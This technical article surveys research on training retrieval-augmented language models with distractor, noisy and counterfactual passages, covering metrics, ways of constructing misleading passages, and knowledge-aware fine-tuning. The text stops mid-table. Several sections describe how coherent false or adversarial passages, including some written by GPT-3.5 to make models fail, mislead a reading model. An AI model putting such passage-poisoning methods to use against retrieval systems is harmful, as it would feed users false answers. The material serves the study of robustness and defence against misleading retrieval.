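# Training language models on noisy, distractor and counterfactual retrieved passages

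## Why retrieved passages mislead language models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system gives a language model passages of text before the model answers a question. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, and because adding a document to a search index costs far less than retraining a model. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting and educational chatbots among the uses of RAG.

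Search systems sometimes return passages that are off topic, on topic but missing the answer, or false. A model that would have answered correctly on its own often answers incorrectly after reading such a passage. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to fix this by further training models on questions paired with bad passages. This generally raises scores when the passages are bad, but it is less clear whether the model has learned to tell good passages from bad ones or just relies less on passages of any kind.

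### From question to answer

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, illustrate the problem with the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" The answer is Steve Burton, who took the role of Jason Morgan on the American soap opera in 1991 and has left and returned several times. He signed a new three-year contract in June 2026 (Levinsky, 2026: *General Hospital Comings & Goings*).

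*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical RAG system. The system searches a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia, split into about 21 million passages of about 100 words each. A neural network, the encoder, turns each passage *d* and the question *q* into vectors (lists of numbers). The retriever scores every passage by the dot product of the two vectors, s(q, d) = q · d, which tends to be large when the texts have similar meanings, and keeps the few highest-scoring passages. A program pastes these into the prompt between an instruction and the question. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it, including the passages.

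The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it contains the answer. A short biography of the actor Jason Gerhardt scores well because it shares a first name, a profession and a television show with the question, although Gerhardt played a different character, Cooper Barrett. Once the biography is in the prompt, it appears where a good passage would, and nothing marks it as a bad result. When Yoran and colleagues gave it to Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the model answered wrongly, though it had correctly answered "Steve Burton" without any passage. They find this brittleness unsurprising, since ordinary language models are not trained on retrieved passages.

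### Memory and fine-tuning

The correct answer came from the model's memory, or parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer using only its weights, the numbers set during training. A model's closed-book answer is the one it gives when it sees only the question. For practical purposes, a model "knows" a fact if its closed-book answer is right. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) test memory this way, giving the model the question and a few worked examples but no passage.

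Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on pairs of an input and a target answer. Here the input is a question with its passages. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, write the quantity to be lowered, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

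where x′ is the input, y the target answer, |y| its length in tokens and θ the weights. Suppose that "Steve" and "Burton" are one token each. If the model gives "Steve" a probability of 0.5, and then "Burton" 0.9, the loss is about 0.40. If the probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.99, it falls to about 0.06. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower this number, averaged over many examples.

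The loss is computed only on the answer. A model can produce "Steve Burton" by reading the Gerhardt biography, finding no answer in it and answering from memory, or by giving the passage hardly any weight. If both routes give the target the same probability, the loss is the same and can't be used to distinguish them, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting this kind of training.

Fine-tuning seems to change how a model uses its knowledge more than how much it knows. In *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions with no passage and saw little improvement on four of five datasets. The exception was a set of multi-turn conversations, where the models probably had to learn the format.

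### How researchers score an answer

The two standard scores, exact match (EM) and F1, come from *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a widely used set of more than 100,000 reading questions. EM is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. If a question has several references, the best score counts, and scores are averaged over all questions.

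If the reference answer is "Steve Burton" and a model answers "the actor Steve Burton", EM is 0. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. The answer "Richard Burton" also has an EM of 0, but it has an F1 of 0.5 even though it names the wrong person.

Language models tend to write longer answers than the references, so some researchers use looser measures. Shen and colleagues report recall alone. Cuconasu and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains any accepted answer. That rule rejects "Roosevelt" when the reference is "President Roosevelt", but would accept a hedge such as "either Steve Burton or Billy Miller". None of these scores shows where an answer came from. A model that already knows who plays Jason gets full marks with a good passage whether or not it used the passage.

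### Gold passages, distractors and false passages

A gold passage is one from which the correct answer can be derived, such as Levinsky's news item about Burton's contract. A distractor does not contain the answer. The Gerhardt biography is a hard distractor because it is on topic, while a passage on the colour of Napoléon's horse would be an easy one. A counterfactual passage is on topic but contains a false answer. Experimenters usually make one by replacing the answer in a gold passage with another plausible name, so that Billy Miller plays Jason, for example.

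The literature has no settled vocabulary for these.

| Term | Cuconasu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | gold document | golden retrieval context | relevant context |
| Hard distractor | distracting document | relevant retrieval noise | hard irrelevant context |
| Easy distractor | random document | irrelevant retrieval noise | easy irrelevant context |
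| Counterfactual passage | (not studied) | counterfactual retrieval noise | counterfactual context |

"Relevant" means different things in different papers. Li and colleagues call a passage relevant if it logically entails an answer to the question, while Fang and colleagues use "relevant noise" for passages that only look as if they might.

Hard distractors lower accuracy even when the gold passage is also present. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues with Llama-2-7B. The model answered 56% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy to 46% or 43%, depending on the order of the passages, and adding eighteen lowered it to as low as 18%.

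The original set-up depressed all the scores by cutting every answer off after 15 tokens and asking for at most five. With a better prompt and more room to answer, the same model reached 81% on the gold passage alone. Mazuryk and colleagues did not rerun the hard distractors under the better conditions, so the size of the drop may be partly an artefact of the old ones. They did rerun the easy distractors, random documents that Cuconasu and colleagues had reported could improve accuracy by up to 35%. With the better prompt that benefit disappeared, and adding fourteen random documents lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 81% to 79%.

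An easy distractor is close to harmless beside a gold passage. Fang and colleagues tested six models with a gold passage plus one kind of noise and found declines from 0.2% to 13.43%. Off-topic text had relatively little effect on the more capable models. An easy distractor can still hurt when it is the only passage. Yoran and colleagues found that giving their prompted model a random passage lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on average.

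### The two abilities wanted

Yoran and colleagues ask two things of a robust model: a relevant passage should improve its performance, and an irrelevant one should not hurt it. Shen and colleagues turn this into a formula for the ideal probability of an answer *a*, given the question *q* and the retrieved text *c*:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) = \begin{cases} \delta(a - a^*) & \text{if } a^* \in c \\ p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

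Here a\* is the correct answer, and δ(a − a\*) puts all the probability on it. The model should return the correct answer if the retrieved text contains it, and otherwise answer as though it had seen no passage.

This standard is demanding and, in one respect, odd. If the model does not know who plays Jason and sees only the Gerhardt biography, the formula requires the same wrong guess the model would have made without the biography. Declining to answer seems more sensible. Shen and colleagues reject a general policy of declining whenever the passage is unhelpful, because the system could then be no more accurate than its retriever and would waste what the model knows. This is a good argument for answering from memory when the model knows the fact, but it gives little reason to guess otherwise.

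The more serious gap is that the formula does not explicitly address false passages. Read literally, it puts them in the second line. A text in which Billy Miller plays Jason does not contain "Steve Burton", so the model should fall back on memory. But Shen and colleagues discuss and test only helpful and distracting passages, and their condition depends on a\*, which the experimenter has but the model lacks. The model can check whether a passage contains an answer, but not whether it contains the right one, because that is what the user is asking for.

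Li and colleagues base their definition on whether the passage entails an answer, which a model can check. If it does, the model should give that answer, even when its own memory disagrees. If it doesn't, the model should give its closed-book answer. Shen and colleagues would have the model do the same with gold passages and distractors, but the opposite with false passages. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and the model is expected to answer "The Rolling Stones" because the passage was altered to name that group.

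### Selective and general ignoring

The behaviour wanted therefore depends both on the passage and on what the model already knows.

| Passage shown | Model knows the fact | Model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gold (Steve Burton plays Jason) | "Steve Burton"; passage and memory agree | "Steve Burton", from the passage, even if memory supplies another name |
| Distractor (Gerhardt played Cooper) | "Steve Burton", from memory | The closed-book guess, or no answer |
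| False (Billy Miller plays Jason) | Disputed: "Steve Burton" for accuracy, "Billy Miller" for obedience to the passage | Declining is best; neither source has the truth |

Selective ignoring means disregarding unhelpful passages while still following helpful ones, including those that contradict memory. General ignoring means giving all passages less weight, whatever their quality. The two are very hard to tell apart in the left-hand column, because a model that ignored every passage would answer "Steve Burton" in all three cells and appear to have excellent noise robustness (how well accuracy holds up when the passages are bad).

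A test can easily miss the difference between a model that ignores only distractors and one that ignores all retrieved passages. In an idealised example, a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. Before training, it copies from whatever passage it sees, so it scores 100 with gold passages and about 0 with distractors. If it learned to ignore only distractors, it would score 100 with gold passages and 60 with distractors. If it learned to ignore all passages, it would score 60 with both. The distractor score rises from about 0 to 60 in either case, so an experiment that reports only that score can't tell them apart. Reporting the gold-passage score as well doesn't help if the experiment uses only the 60 questions the model can already answer, because it would get them all right in either case.

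The top right cell, a gold passage for a fact the model does not know, separates them. Even there, the result can overstate how well the model uses passages, because general ignoring comes in degrees. A model that gives passages somewhat less weight may still use one when it remembers no answer, yet override it when it confidently remembers a wrong one. A more sensitive test is a passage that answers the question and contradicts the model's memory. How often the model follows such a passage is its context reliance, which Li and colleagues call controllability.

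Experimenters can produce these contradictions in bulk by writing counterfactual passages, but studies disagree on how a model should respond to them. If a model sees the Billy Miller passage and answers "Steve Burton", Fang and colleagues would score it well for noise robustness, while Li and colleagues would score it badly for controllability. One important difference between the designs is that Fang and colleagues always put the false passage next to a gold one, so the model can compare them, whereas the false passage in the Rolling Stones example appears alone.

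### A false passage can look like an update

Li and colleagues want models to follow counterfactual passages, even though they are false, because the passages stand in for corrections to outdated facts. A model's memory goes stale, and correcting it with a passage in the prompt is cheaper than retraining. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark of conflicting information, treats misinformation and change over time as separate causes of conflict, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes updated information as a common cause of conflict between prompt and memory.

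Someone who knows the history can tell a genuine update from a false passage, but the model may not be able to. Billy Miller played Jason from October 2014 until 2017. Suppose a model has learned the answer "Steve Burton" and is given the sentence "Billy Miller plays Jason on General Hospital." The model should follow that sentence in 2015, when it is a genuine update, but ignore it in 2026, when it is false. Because the question, passage and weights are the same in both years, the model's answer probabilities are also the same, and fine-tuning cannot make it right both times.

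Fine-tuning can set a policy for whether a model follows a retrieved passage or its own memory when the two disagree. Suppose there is only one passage, exactly one of the two sources is right, and the passage is right in a share *u* of cases. A model that always follows the passage is right in a share *u* of these conflicts, and one that always relies on memory is right in a share 1 − *u*. Following the passage is therefore more accurate whenever *u* is above one half. A training set made of deliberate falsehoods with true target answers has *u* = 0. The counterfactual examples of Li and colleagues, where the target is whatever the passage states, amount to *u* = 1. Neither value is much evidence of how often a real search index is right when it disagrees with a model.

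To break the tie, a model needs something beyond the claim itself: a date, the identity of the source, or a second passage. Levinsky's article has a date, but a 100-word extract might not include it. Further passages help only if the model weighs them properly, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that seven current models still fall short at this and favour whichever evidence comes first. Li and colleagues suggest, as future work, ranking sources by trust, with some above the model's own memory and others below it.

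## How the unhelpful and false passages are made

Training on bad passages takes hundreds or thousands of them, and search results are not labeled as unhelpful or false. Researchers therefore collect or write the bad passages themselves, using methods that range from picking a passage at random to having a language model write a false one. Most of these methods leave some trace that distinguishes bad passages from good ones, and a model can lower its loss by learning to detect that trace instead of evaluating what the passage says.

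### Unaltered search results

The simplest method is to show the model a passage that the search system fetched for another question. A model asked who plays Jason on *General Hospital* might get a paragraph about Napoléon's horse. This distractor is easy to spot because it is off topic. A model can learn to discard it because it shares almost no words with the question, but learning to do that helps little with the Gerhardt biography.

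A low-ranked result for the same question is usually closer to the subject than a random passage is. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, compared the two. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from five retrieved passages, added one more passage and counted how many answers stayed correct. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, adding the sixth-ranked result left fewer answers correct than adding a random passage did for five of seven models. The clue that a low-ranked result is unhelpful is that it matches the question less closely than a gold passage would.

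Training on low-ranked passages may also teach a model to ignore passages in general. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained Google's T5 model on passages from different positions in the search ranking. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more often the trained model ignored a gold passage with an altered answer and gave the original answer instead.

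To make a hard distractor, the developer takes the top search results, removes any that contain the answer and keeps the highest-ranked one left. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but one retrieved passage, about a later English dub, gives 29 September 2007. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, answered with the 2007 date even though the gold passage was also in the prompt. The distractor was an unaltered search result, so it had no traces of editing. The main risk of this method is that the chosen passage may still answer the question.

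### Swapping the answer in a gold passage

Longpre and colleagues wrote a program that turns gold passages into counterfactual ones. It first finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then draws another answer of the same type from the dataset and substitutes it wherever the original answer appears in the passage.

Suppose the gold passage is this one, written here for illustration:

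> Steve Burton plays Jason Morgan on General Hospital. Burton first took the role in 1991. He signed a new three-year contract in June 2026.

The program tags "Steve Burton" as a person and draws another person at random. In one of Longpre and colleagues' own examples it drew the fashion designer Mary Quant, who replaced Saint Peter at the gates of heaven. Replacing exact matches of "Steve Burton" gives:

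> Mary Quant plays Jason Morgan on General Hospital. Burton first took the role in 1991. He signed a new three-year contract in June 2026.

The second sentence now mentions a Burton who was never introduced, and "he" does not fit Mary Quant. Quant also died in 2023, so she could not have signed a contract in 2026. Only the last problem takes outside knowledge to notice, and none requires knowing who plays Jason. Drawing Billy Miller as the replacement would fix the pronoun but leave the unexplained "Burton".

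Real training data contains the same faults. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 27.5% of the swapped passages checked by hand, the replacement did not fit the surrounding text. The paper shows one swapped passage in which Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with his wife, Gaye Raymond, though the real founder was Roy Raymond. In another, the 1995 season of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, became the "between 1652 and 1674" season.

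The choice of replacement affects how fluent the edited passage is. Human graders for Longpre and colleagues judged 98% of unedited passages fluent, compared with 84% of those with a random replacement of the same type. They also judged 98% fluent when the program drew names from Wikidata, a public database, and controlled for their popularity. Each figure is based on only 80 to 100 examples. Li and colleagues generate plausible false answers, which should also avoid the oddest results.

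### Passages written by a language model

A language model can write a false passage from scratch and keep its details consistent. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) began with a model's closed-book answer, such as "Demis Hassabis" for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They changed the answer, in this case to "Jeff Dean", and had ChatGPT write evidence for it. A second model then checked that the passage supported the new answer.

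Coherent false passages were far more persuasive than passages made by swapping in a wrong answer. When a swap made London the capital of the United States but left the Washington Monument there, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." Given two coherent false passages and no other evidence, GPT-4 gave its memorized answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose either that answer or the false one, and Llama-2-7B did so in 2.6%. These are 2023 models, and the prompt told them to rely on the evidence, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier resistance to false passages came from the passages' incoherence.

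Hong and colleagues found a similar difference when false passages were mixed with others. With no false passages, GPT-3.5 had an EM of 50.4 on Natural Questions. When about 35% of the passages were false, its EM fell to 22.7 with swaps and to 16.0 with passages rewritten by GPT-4. However, the prompt for the rewrites asked for text in a "completely different style" from the original, so a model could learn to distrust the style.

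Park and Lee wrote passages to attack the reading model, as earlier researchers had done with word substitutions. They turned an answer into a sentence ("Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen was awarded the first Nobel Prize in Physics"), replaced its names with similar ones to produce a sentence about Jesse Douglas and the first Fields Medal, and used GPT-3.5 to expand that into a passage. They discarded anything that contained the real answer. Adding one such passage made Google's Gemma fail on about 16% of the Natural Questions items it had previously answered correctly. Park and Lee used the passages only for testing, but later researchers generated distractors for training in much the same way.

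### Wrong labels

Most of these methods depend on a program to decide which passages contain the answer. The simplest rule is to search for the answer string, but this accepts passages that contain the string without answering the question and rejects passages that word the answer differently.

A passage labelled as a distractor may support the answer in different words. If the reference answer is "Mark Twain", a string search will miss a passage that names only Samuel Clemens. Human labels cause a similar problem, because annotators usually mark only a few good passages per question and developers treat the rest as irrelevant. *ARHN* (2026) calls these labelling errors a persistent source of noise in training search models.

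Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-4o as judges to look for these errors. Of 58,568 training questions from Natural Questions, 19,199 (33%) had at least one passage labelled irrelevant that helped answer the question. The share of passages mislabelled was smaller, since the judge could read up to 25 per question and, across all the datasets, about three quarters of the affected questions had only one or two errors. The data was for training search models, not the models that read the results. But the errors probably cluster near the top of the ranking, which is where hard distractors come from.

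The harm from mislabelling a useful passage as a distractor depends on the target answer. If the target is the correct answer, the result is just another training example with a gold passage. If the target is a refusal or the model's own closed-book answer, the example trains the model to ignore a correct passage.

The opposite error is to label a passage "gold" because it contains the answer string, even though it doesn't support the answer. If the answer is "Steve Burton", a string search would accept an interview in which he talks only about his children. The problem is worse for short answers. The answer to a question in Natural Questions about how many countries belong to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, is 14, which would match a passage about a meeting on 14 June. Training on such a passage rewards the model for an answer that the text does not justify.

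There is little direct evidence of how common this is. Longpre and colleagues asked graders to highlight the answer in unedited passages, and the graders chose the reference answer 91% of the time. The other 9% is a rough upper limit on its frequency in that small sample, since some graders may have chosen a different but acceptable phrase.

A label can also go out of date. Park and Lee found one passage that gives OPEC 14 members as of May 2017 and another that gives 15 as of June 2018. Both may be right for their dates, but a program that labels passages by comparing them with the older reference answer would mark the newer one as false. Swapping can cause a similar error if the replacement is another name for the same person, because the passage labeled false is still true.

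### Scoring how distracting a passage is

Even among passages that are correctly labelled as distractors, some mislead models much more than others. Amiraz and colleagues measure this by giving a model one question *q* and one unhelpful passage *p*. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

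$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

In practice, the distracting effect is one minus the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model does not have to write anything. If that probability is 0.03, the distracting effect is 0.97.

The score is meaningful only if the passage is unhelpful. A gold passage mislabelled as a distractor would also score close to 1, because the model would be right to answer. Choosing the highest-scoring passages could therefore pick out mislabelled ones. To prevent this, Amiraz and colleagues discard a passage if it contains the answer string or if a separate model judges that it implies the answer. This rule is cautious for selecting distractors, but it is loose for identifying gold passages because the string alone is enough for a passage to count as relevant.

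A model that ignores the instruction to decline will also produce high scores. Falcon-3-3B, one of the seven models tested, often ignored it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore recommend using the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

They collected candidates in three ways. The first was an ordinary search of Wikipedia, with or without a reranker, a second model that re-orders the top 20 results. The second was a search for text that resembles the question but not its answer. It replaces the question's vector with

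$$E^{\text{sub}}(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

where E_Q(q) is the vector of the question, E_D(a) is that of the answer and λ sets how strongly to avoid the answer. Under dot-product scoring, a passage *d* then gets q · d − λ(a · d), so it loses points for resembling the answer. A value of λ = 1 worked best. At 0.5 the search returned almost the same passages as before, and at 2 most results were too far from the topic to distract the model.

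The third way was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write four kinds of passage:

- A related-topic passage discusses something close to the question but omits the answer.
- A hypothetical passage describes an imagined or past situation in which the answer would be different.
- A negation gives a wrong answer and says that it is wrong.
- A modal statement offers a wrong answer as a guess.

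Search results near the top of the ranking were the most distracting, and reranking made them more so. Better search systems may therefore return fewer bad passages, but the ones they do return may be more misleading. The top reranked distractor was the most distracting candidate more often than any other, although for about 48% of questions another method found a more distracting one. Among the generated passages, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. The ranking from most to least distracting was largely the same across the seven models.

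A higher score also predicted a larger drop in accuracy when the gold passage was present. Amiraz and colleagues called a distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. On Natural Questions, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor.

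### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues then tested whether hard distractors make better training data. They built three training sets from the same 800 Natural Questions queries, with five passages for each query and the correct answer as the target. "Retrieve" used the top five search results, and "Rerank" used the top five after reranking. In "Hard", half the examples had one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half had only distracting passages.

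They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on each set. The test questions came from Natural Questions and three datasets not used in training: PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQA. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Model and test set | No fine-tuning | Retrieve | Rerank | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 37.9 | 40.7 | 39.7 | **42.8** |
| 3B, PopQA | 35.9 | 40.1 | 39.1 | **43.2** |
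| 3B, TriviaQA | 67.8 | 67.6 | 64.7 | **74.5** |
| 3B, WebQA | 41.9 | 42.1 | 41.3 | **49.7** |
| 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 | **49.4** |
| 8B, PopQA | 39.3 | 49.5 | **51.2** | 50.4 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 73.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 | **82.0** |
| 8B, WebQA | 40.6 | 48.0 | 48.6 | **51.0** |

The reported gain of up to 7.5% over conventional training sets is in percentage points and comes from the 3B model on WebQA, where accuracy rose from 42.1% to 49.7%. The Hard set came first in seven of the eight comparisons. In the exception, PopQA with the 8B model, the difference was not statistically significant.

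Most of the improvement came from prompts in which no passage contained the answer. On these, the 3B model scored 54.1% on TriviaQA after Hard training, compared with 36.9% after Retrieve training. When a relevant passage was present, its score rose only from 79.4% to 82.3%. The 8B model became slightly worse at using relevant passages. When given them on Natural Questions, it scored 59.8% after Hard training, compared with 63.2% after Rerank training.

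It is unclear how much of this is due to the difficulty of the distractors. Half the Hard examples had no relevant passage, compared with only about a fifth of ordinary Natural Questions prompts, so the Hard set gave the models far more training in answering from memory. A fairer comparison would use weak distractors but keep the same proportion of examples without a relevant passage.

The test sets also favour Hard training, because each one mixes prompts built in all three ways and the published scores imply that about half are Hard. On the ordinary search results alone, with or without reranking, the 8B model did worse on all four datasets after Hard training than after training on the better of the two conventional sets. The 3B model did worse on Natural Questions and PopQA but better on TriviaQA and WebQA.

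A developer using the 8B model with an ordinary search engine would therefore have done better to train it on ordinary search results. The 8B model gave more correct answers from memory and fewer from good passages, which would also happen if it had learned to ignore passages in general. That explanation fits the 3B model less well, because on TriviaQA and WebQA it also improved when the passages were relevant.

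### Spotting the edit instead of the falsehood

When every false passage in a training set is edited and every true one is untouched, a model that learns to detect signs of editing, such as stray surnames, will do as well in training as one that learns to detect false claims. It will then fail on a false passage that somebody wrote carelessly but consistently.

Hong and colleagues come closest to testing this. They took FiD, a question-answering model built on T5 with 220 million parameters, and added a small classifier, trained on entity swaps, that labels each passage as altered or original. When about a quarter of the passages in the Natural Questions test set had swapped entities, the classifier caught 65% of them, and 96% of the passages it flagged were altered.

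The classifier must have detected many of the edits from something in the text itself, because it is unlikely to have known the facts. Hong and colleagues also tested it on TriviaQA without training it on that dataset. It caught 58% of the altered passages, and 90% of its flags were correct, although FiD could answer only 4.3% of the questions from memory. The classifier also could not have compared the altered passages with the others, because it judges each one separately.

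This is strong evidence for a shortcut but not proof, because a model may flag a wrong name as implausible even when it can't produce the right one. The classifier also caught far more than the 27.5% of swaps that looked wrong to human readers, so it was using either subtler traces of the swap or some background knowledge.

The same program altered both datasets and would have left the same traces in each, so the classifier's success on TriviaQA does not show that it avoids shortcuts, though Hong and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. They warn elsewhere that implausible swaps could encourage shortcuts, which is why they created the GPT-written passages. They also conclude that a classifier has to train on both swapped and GPT-written passages to handle both, though one that recognised falsehood itself should not need to.

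A cleaner test, which Hong and colleagues did not run, would add passages that are edited but still true, and false passages that nobody has edited. If the classifier flagged a faithful GPT paraphrase, it would be detecting the rewriting. Longpre and colleagues ran a similar check on a question-answering model and found that even a harmless edit can change a model's answer. They replaced the answer in the passage with another name for the same thing. On questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, it then gave neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of these cases, 40% were the original answer in slightly different words, so the true effect is smaller.

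Research on detecting misinformation has run into the same problem. *SoK* (2023) re-tested a fake-news classifier whose true training articles all came from Reuters. An article's house style affected the classifier's verdicts, and the classifier's accuracy on modified articles was about 50%, no better than chance. *Synthetic Misinformers* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) studied false photo captions made by swapping names. Detectors given only the caption could outperform detectors also given the photo, which suggests that the swap had left a clue in the wording.

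*MemoReason* (2026) tested nine recent models on documents with replaced names and other details. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement, all nine did significantly worse than on the originals. This makes it harder to measure context reliance with swapped passages, because a model that fails to give the swapped-in answer may have relied on memory or reasoned badly about an unfamiliar text.

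## What answer the model is trained to give when the passage is bad

What a model learns from a bad passage depends on the target answer. Suppose a developer asks a model who plays Jason on *General Hospital* and gives it a false passage that names Billy Miller. Training rewards the model for overriding the passage if the target is "Steve Burton", and for following it if the target is "Billy Miller".

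Researchers have used four kinds of target, and the effect of each depends on whether the model already knows the fact.

| Target answer | If the model knows the fact | If the model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Rewards answering from memory | Rewards an answer that neither the passage nor memory contains |
| The model's closed-book answer | Rewards answering from memory | Rewards repeating a wrong guess, whatever the passage |
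| The passage's false answer | Rewards following the passage over memory | Rewards reading the passage |
| "Unknown" | Rewards withholding a correct answer | Rewards admitting the gap |

The true answer and the closed-book answer are the same when the model knows the fact. When it doesn't, the model has no way to work out the true answer, so training on that answer can lower its loss only if it memorises the fact or guesses better. Training on the closed-book answer avoids this, but it teaches the model to repeat its own mistakes.

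### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning

Li and colleagues chose their targets to give a model a fixed order of priority: a passage that answers the question, then the model's memory, then a passage that doesn't answer it. They call the method knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). Let *M* be the original model, *M*′ the fine-tuned model, *q* the question, *c* the passage and *a* the answer that the passage gives. Let *r* be 1 if the passage entails an answer and 0 if it does not. KAFT trains the model so that

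$$r = 1:\quad M'(c+q) = a$$

$$r = 0:\quad M'(c+q) = M(q)$$

where + joins the two texts. The model never sees *r*, so it has to work out from the text which line applies.

There are four types of training example. Each target includes a label for the kind of passage, so the model also learns to classify passages.

| Passage | Target in the Jason example |
|---|---|
| Relevant | "Steve Burton (from context)" |
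| Counterfactual | "Billy Miller (from context)" |
| Irrelevant | The closed-book answer, then "(irrelevant context)" |
| None | The closed-book answer, then "(empty context)" |

The model is trained to give the passage's answer whether the passage is relevant or counterfactual. Detecting signs of editing therefore doesn't help it, which is an advantage over training that treats edited passages as false.

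To generate false answers, Li and colleagues gave T5 XXL, the largest T5 model, a prompt that began "Let's play a game of writing fake answers". The prompt then listed example questions, each with a real and a fake answer, and ended with a new question and its real answer. In one example, the question asked for the chief executive of Amazon, the real answer was Jeff Bezos and the fake one was Richard D. Fairbank. When the new question was where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, T5 replaced Hungary with Russia. The researchers discarded fake answers that were too long or too similar to the original, then used the rest to replace the original answer throughout the passage.

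KAFT collected the model's closed-book answers with another prompt, which encouraged it to abstain when it did not know. When the model abstained, the target for irrelevant passages was "unsure". KAFT therefore also trains the model to abstain on some questions, although its sampling weights favour questions that the model had answered correctly. The same weights limited counterfactual passages to about 5% of the training examples.

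### What KAFT changed

Li and colleagues trained T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters and PaLM models, also from Google, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. The training questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD; TriviaQA; QASC, a set of multiple-choice questions; and T-REx, where the model fills in a missing name.

Li and colleagues measured controllability on questions that all five original models could answer from memory. They showed the model a counterfactual passage and counted a success if the output contained more than 80% of the words in the false answer, ignoring common words such as "the". This test is hard because the model has to override a correct answer it already remembers.

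The KAFT paper tested robustness on SQuAD 2.0 passages that human annotators had marked as not answering the question. The model succeeded if fewer than half the words in its answer appeared in the passage. This measures whether the model avoided copying, but not whether its answer was right. For example, when asked how British art survived in Normandy and given a passage about Norman art in Britain, the KAFT model answered "In museums (irrelevant context)", which counts as a success even though it is hardly informative.

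A model that ignored every passage would score close to 100% on robustness but close to zero on controllability, so only high scores on both suggest that a model ignores passages selectively.

The main comparison for KAFT was "noisy" fine-tuning, where the target is always the true answer, whether or not the passage supports it. The largest PaLM model scored 24 times as high on controllability and 6 times as high on robustness after KAFT as it did after noisy fine-tuning. Its robustness was also 1.6 times that of the original model. Accuracy on TriviaQA with ordinary retrieved passages stayed about the same.

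In the larger T5 model, training on fewer counterfactual passages reduced controllability, and training on fewer irrelevant ones reduced robustness. Counterfactual training slightly lowered robustness. The models memorised few of the falsehoods. The share of closed-book answers that matched the false training answers rose from 0.6% to 0.7% in the largest PaLM model. The biggest increase was in the smaller T5, from 6.1% to 7.2%.

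The tests were close to the training data, since in both the same method produced the counterfactual passages and SQuAD 2.0 supplied irrelevant ones. Each result also comes from a single run. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found a model to be less selective in a simplified setting. Fine-tuning taught a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to use counterfactual information in its prompt, but the model still did badly when that information was irrelevant to the question.

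KAFT also needs a new dataset for each model, because closed-book answers differ between models. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, running the model twice at each training step, once without the passage, and using the answer from that run as the target.

### Why unsupported answers teach a model to ignore passages

Li and colleagues also found that a model can become more controllable without counterfactual training if fewer of its training answers lack support in the passage. They compared four training sets without counterfactual passages, and estimated how many answers were unsupported by manually checking a small sample of the TriviaQA examples labelled as relevant.

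| Training set | Unsupported answers (estimate) | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer as target for every passage | 63% | 15% | 37% |
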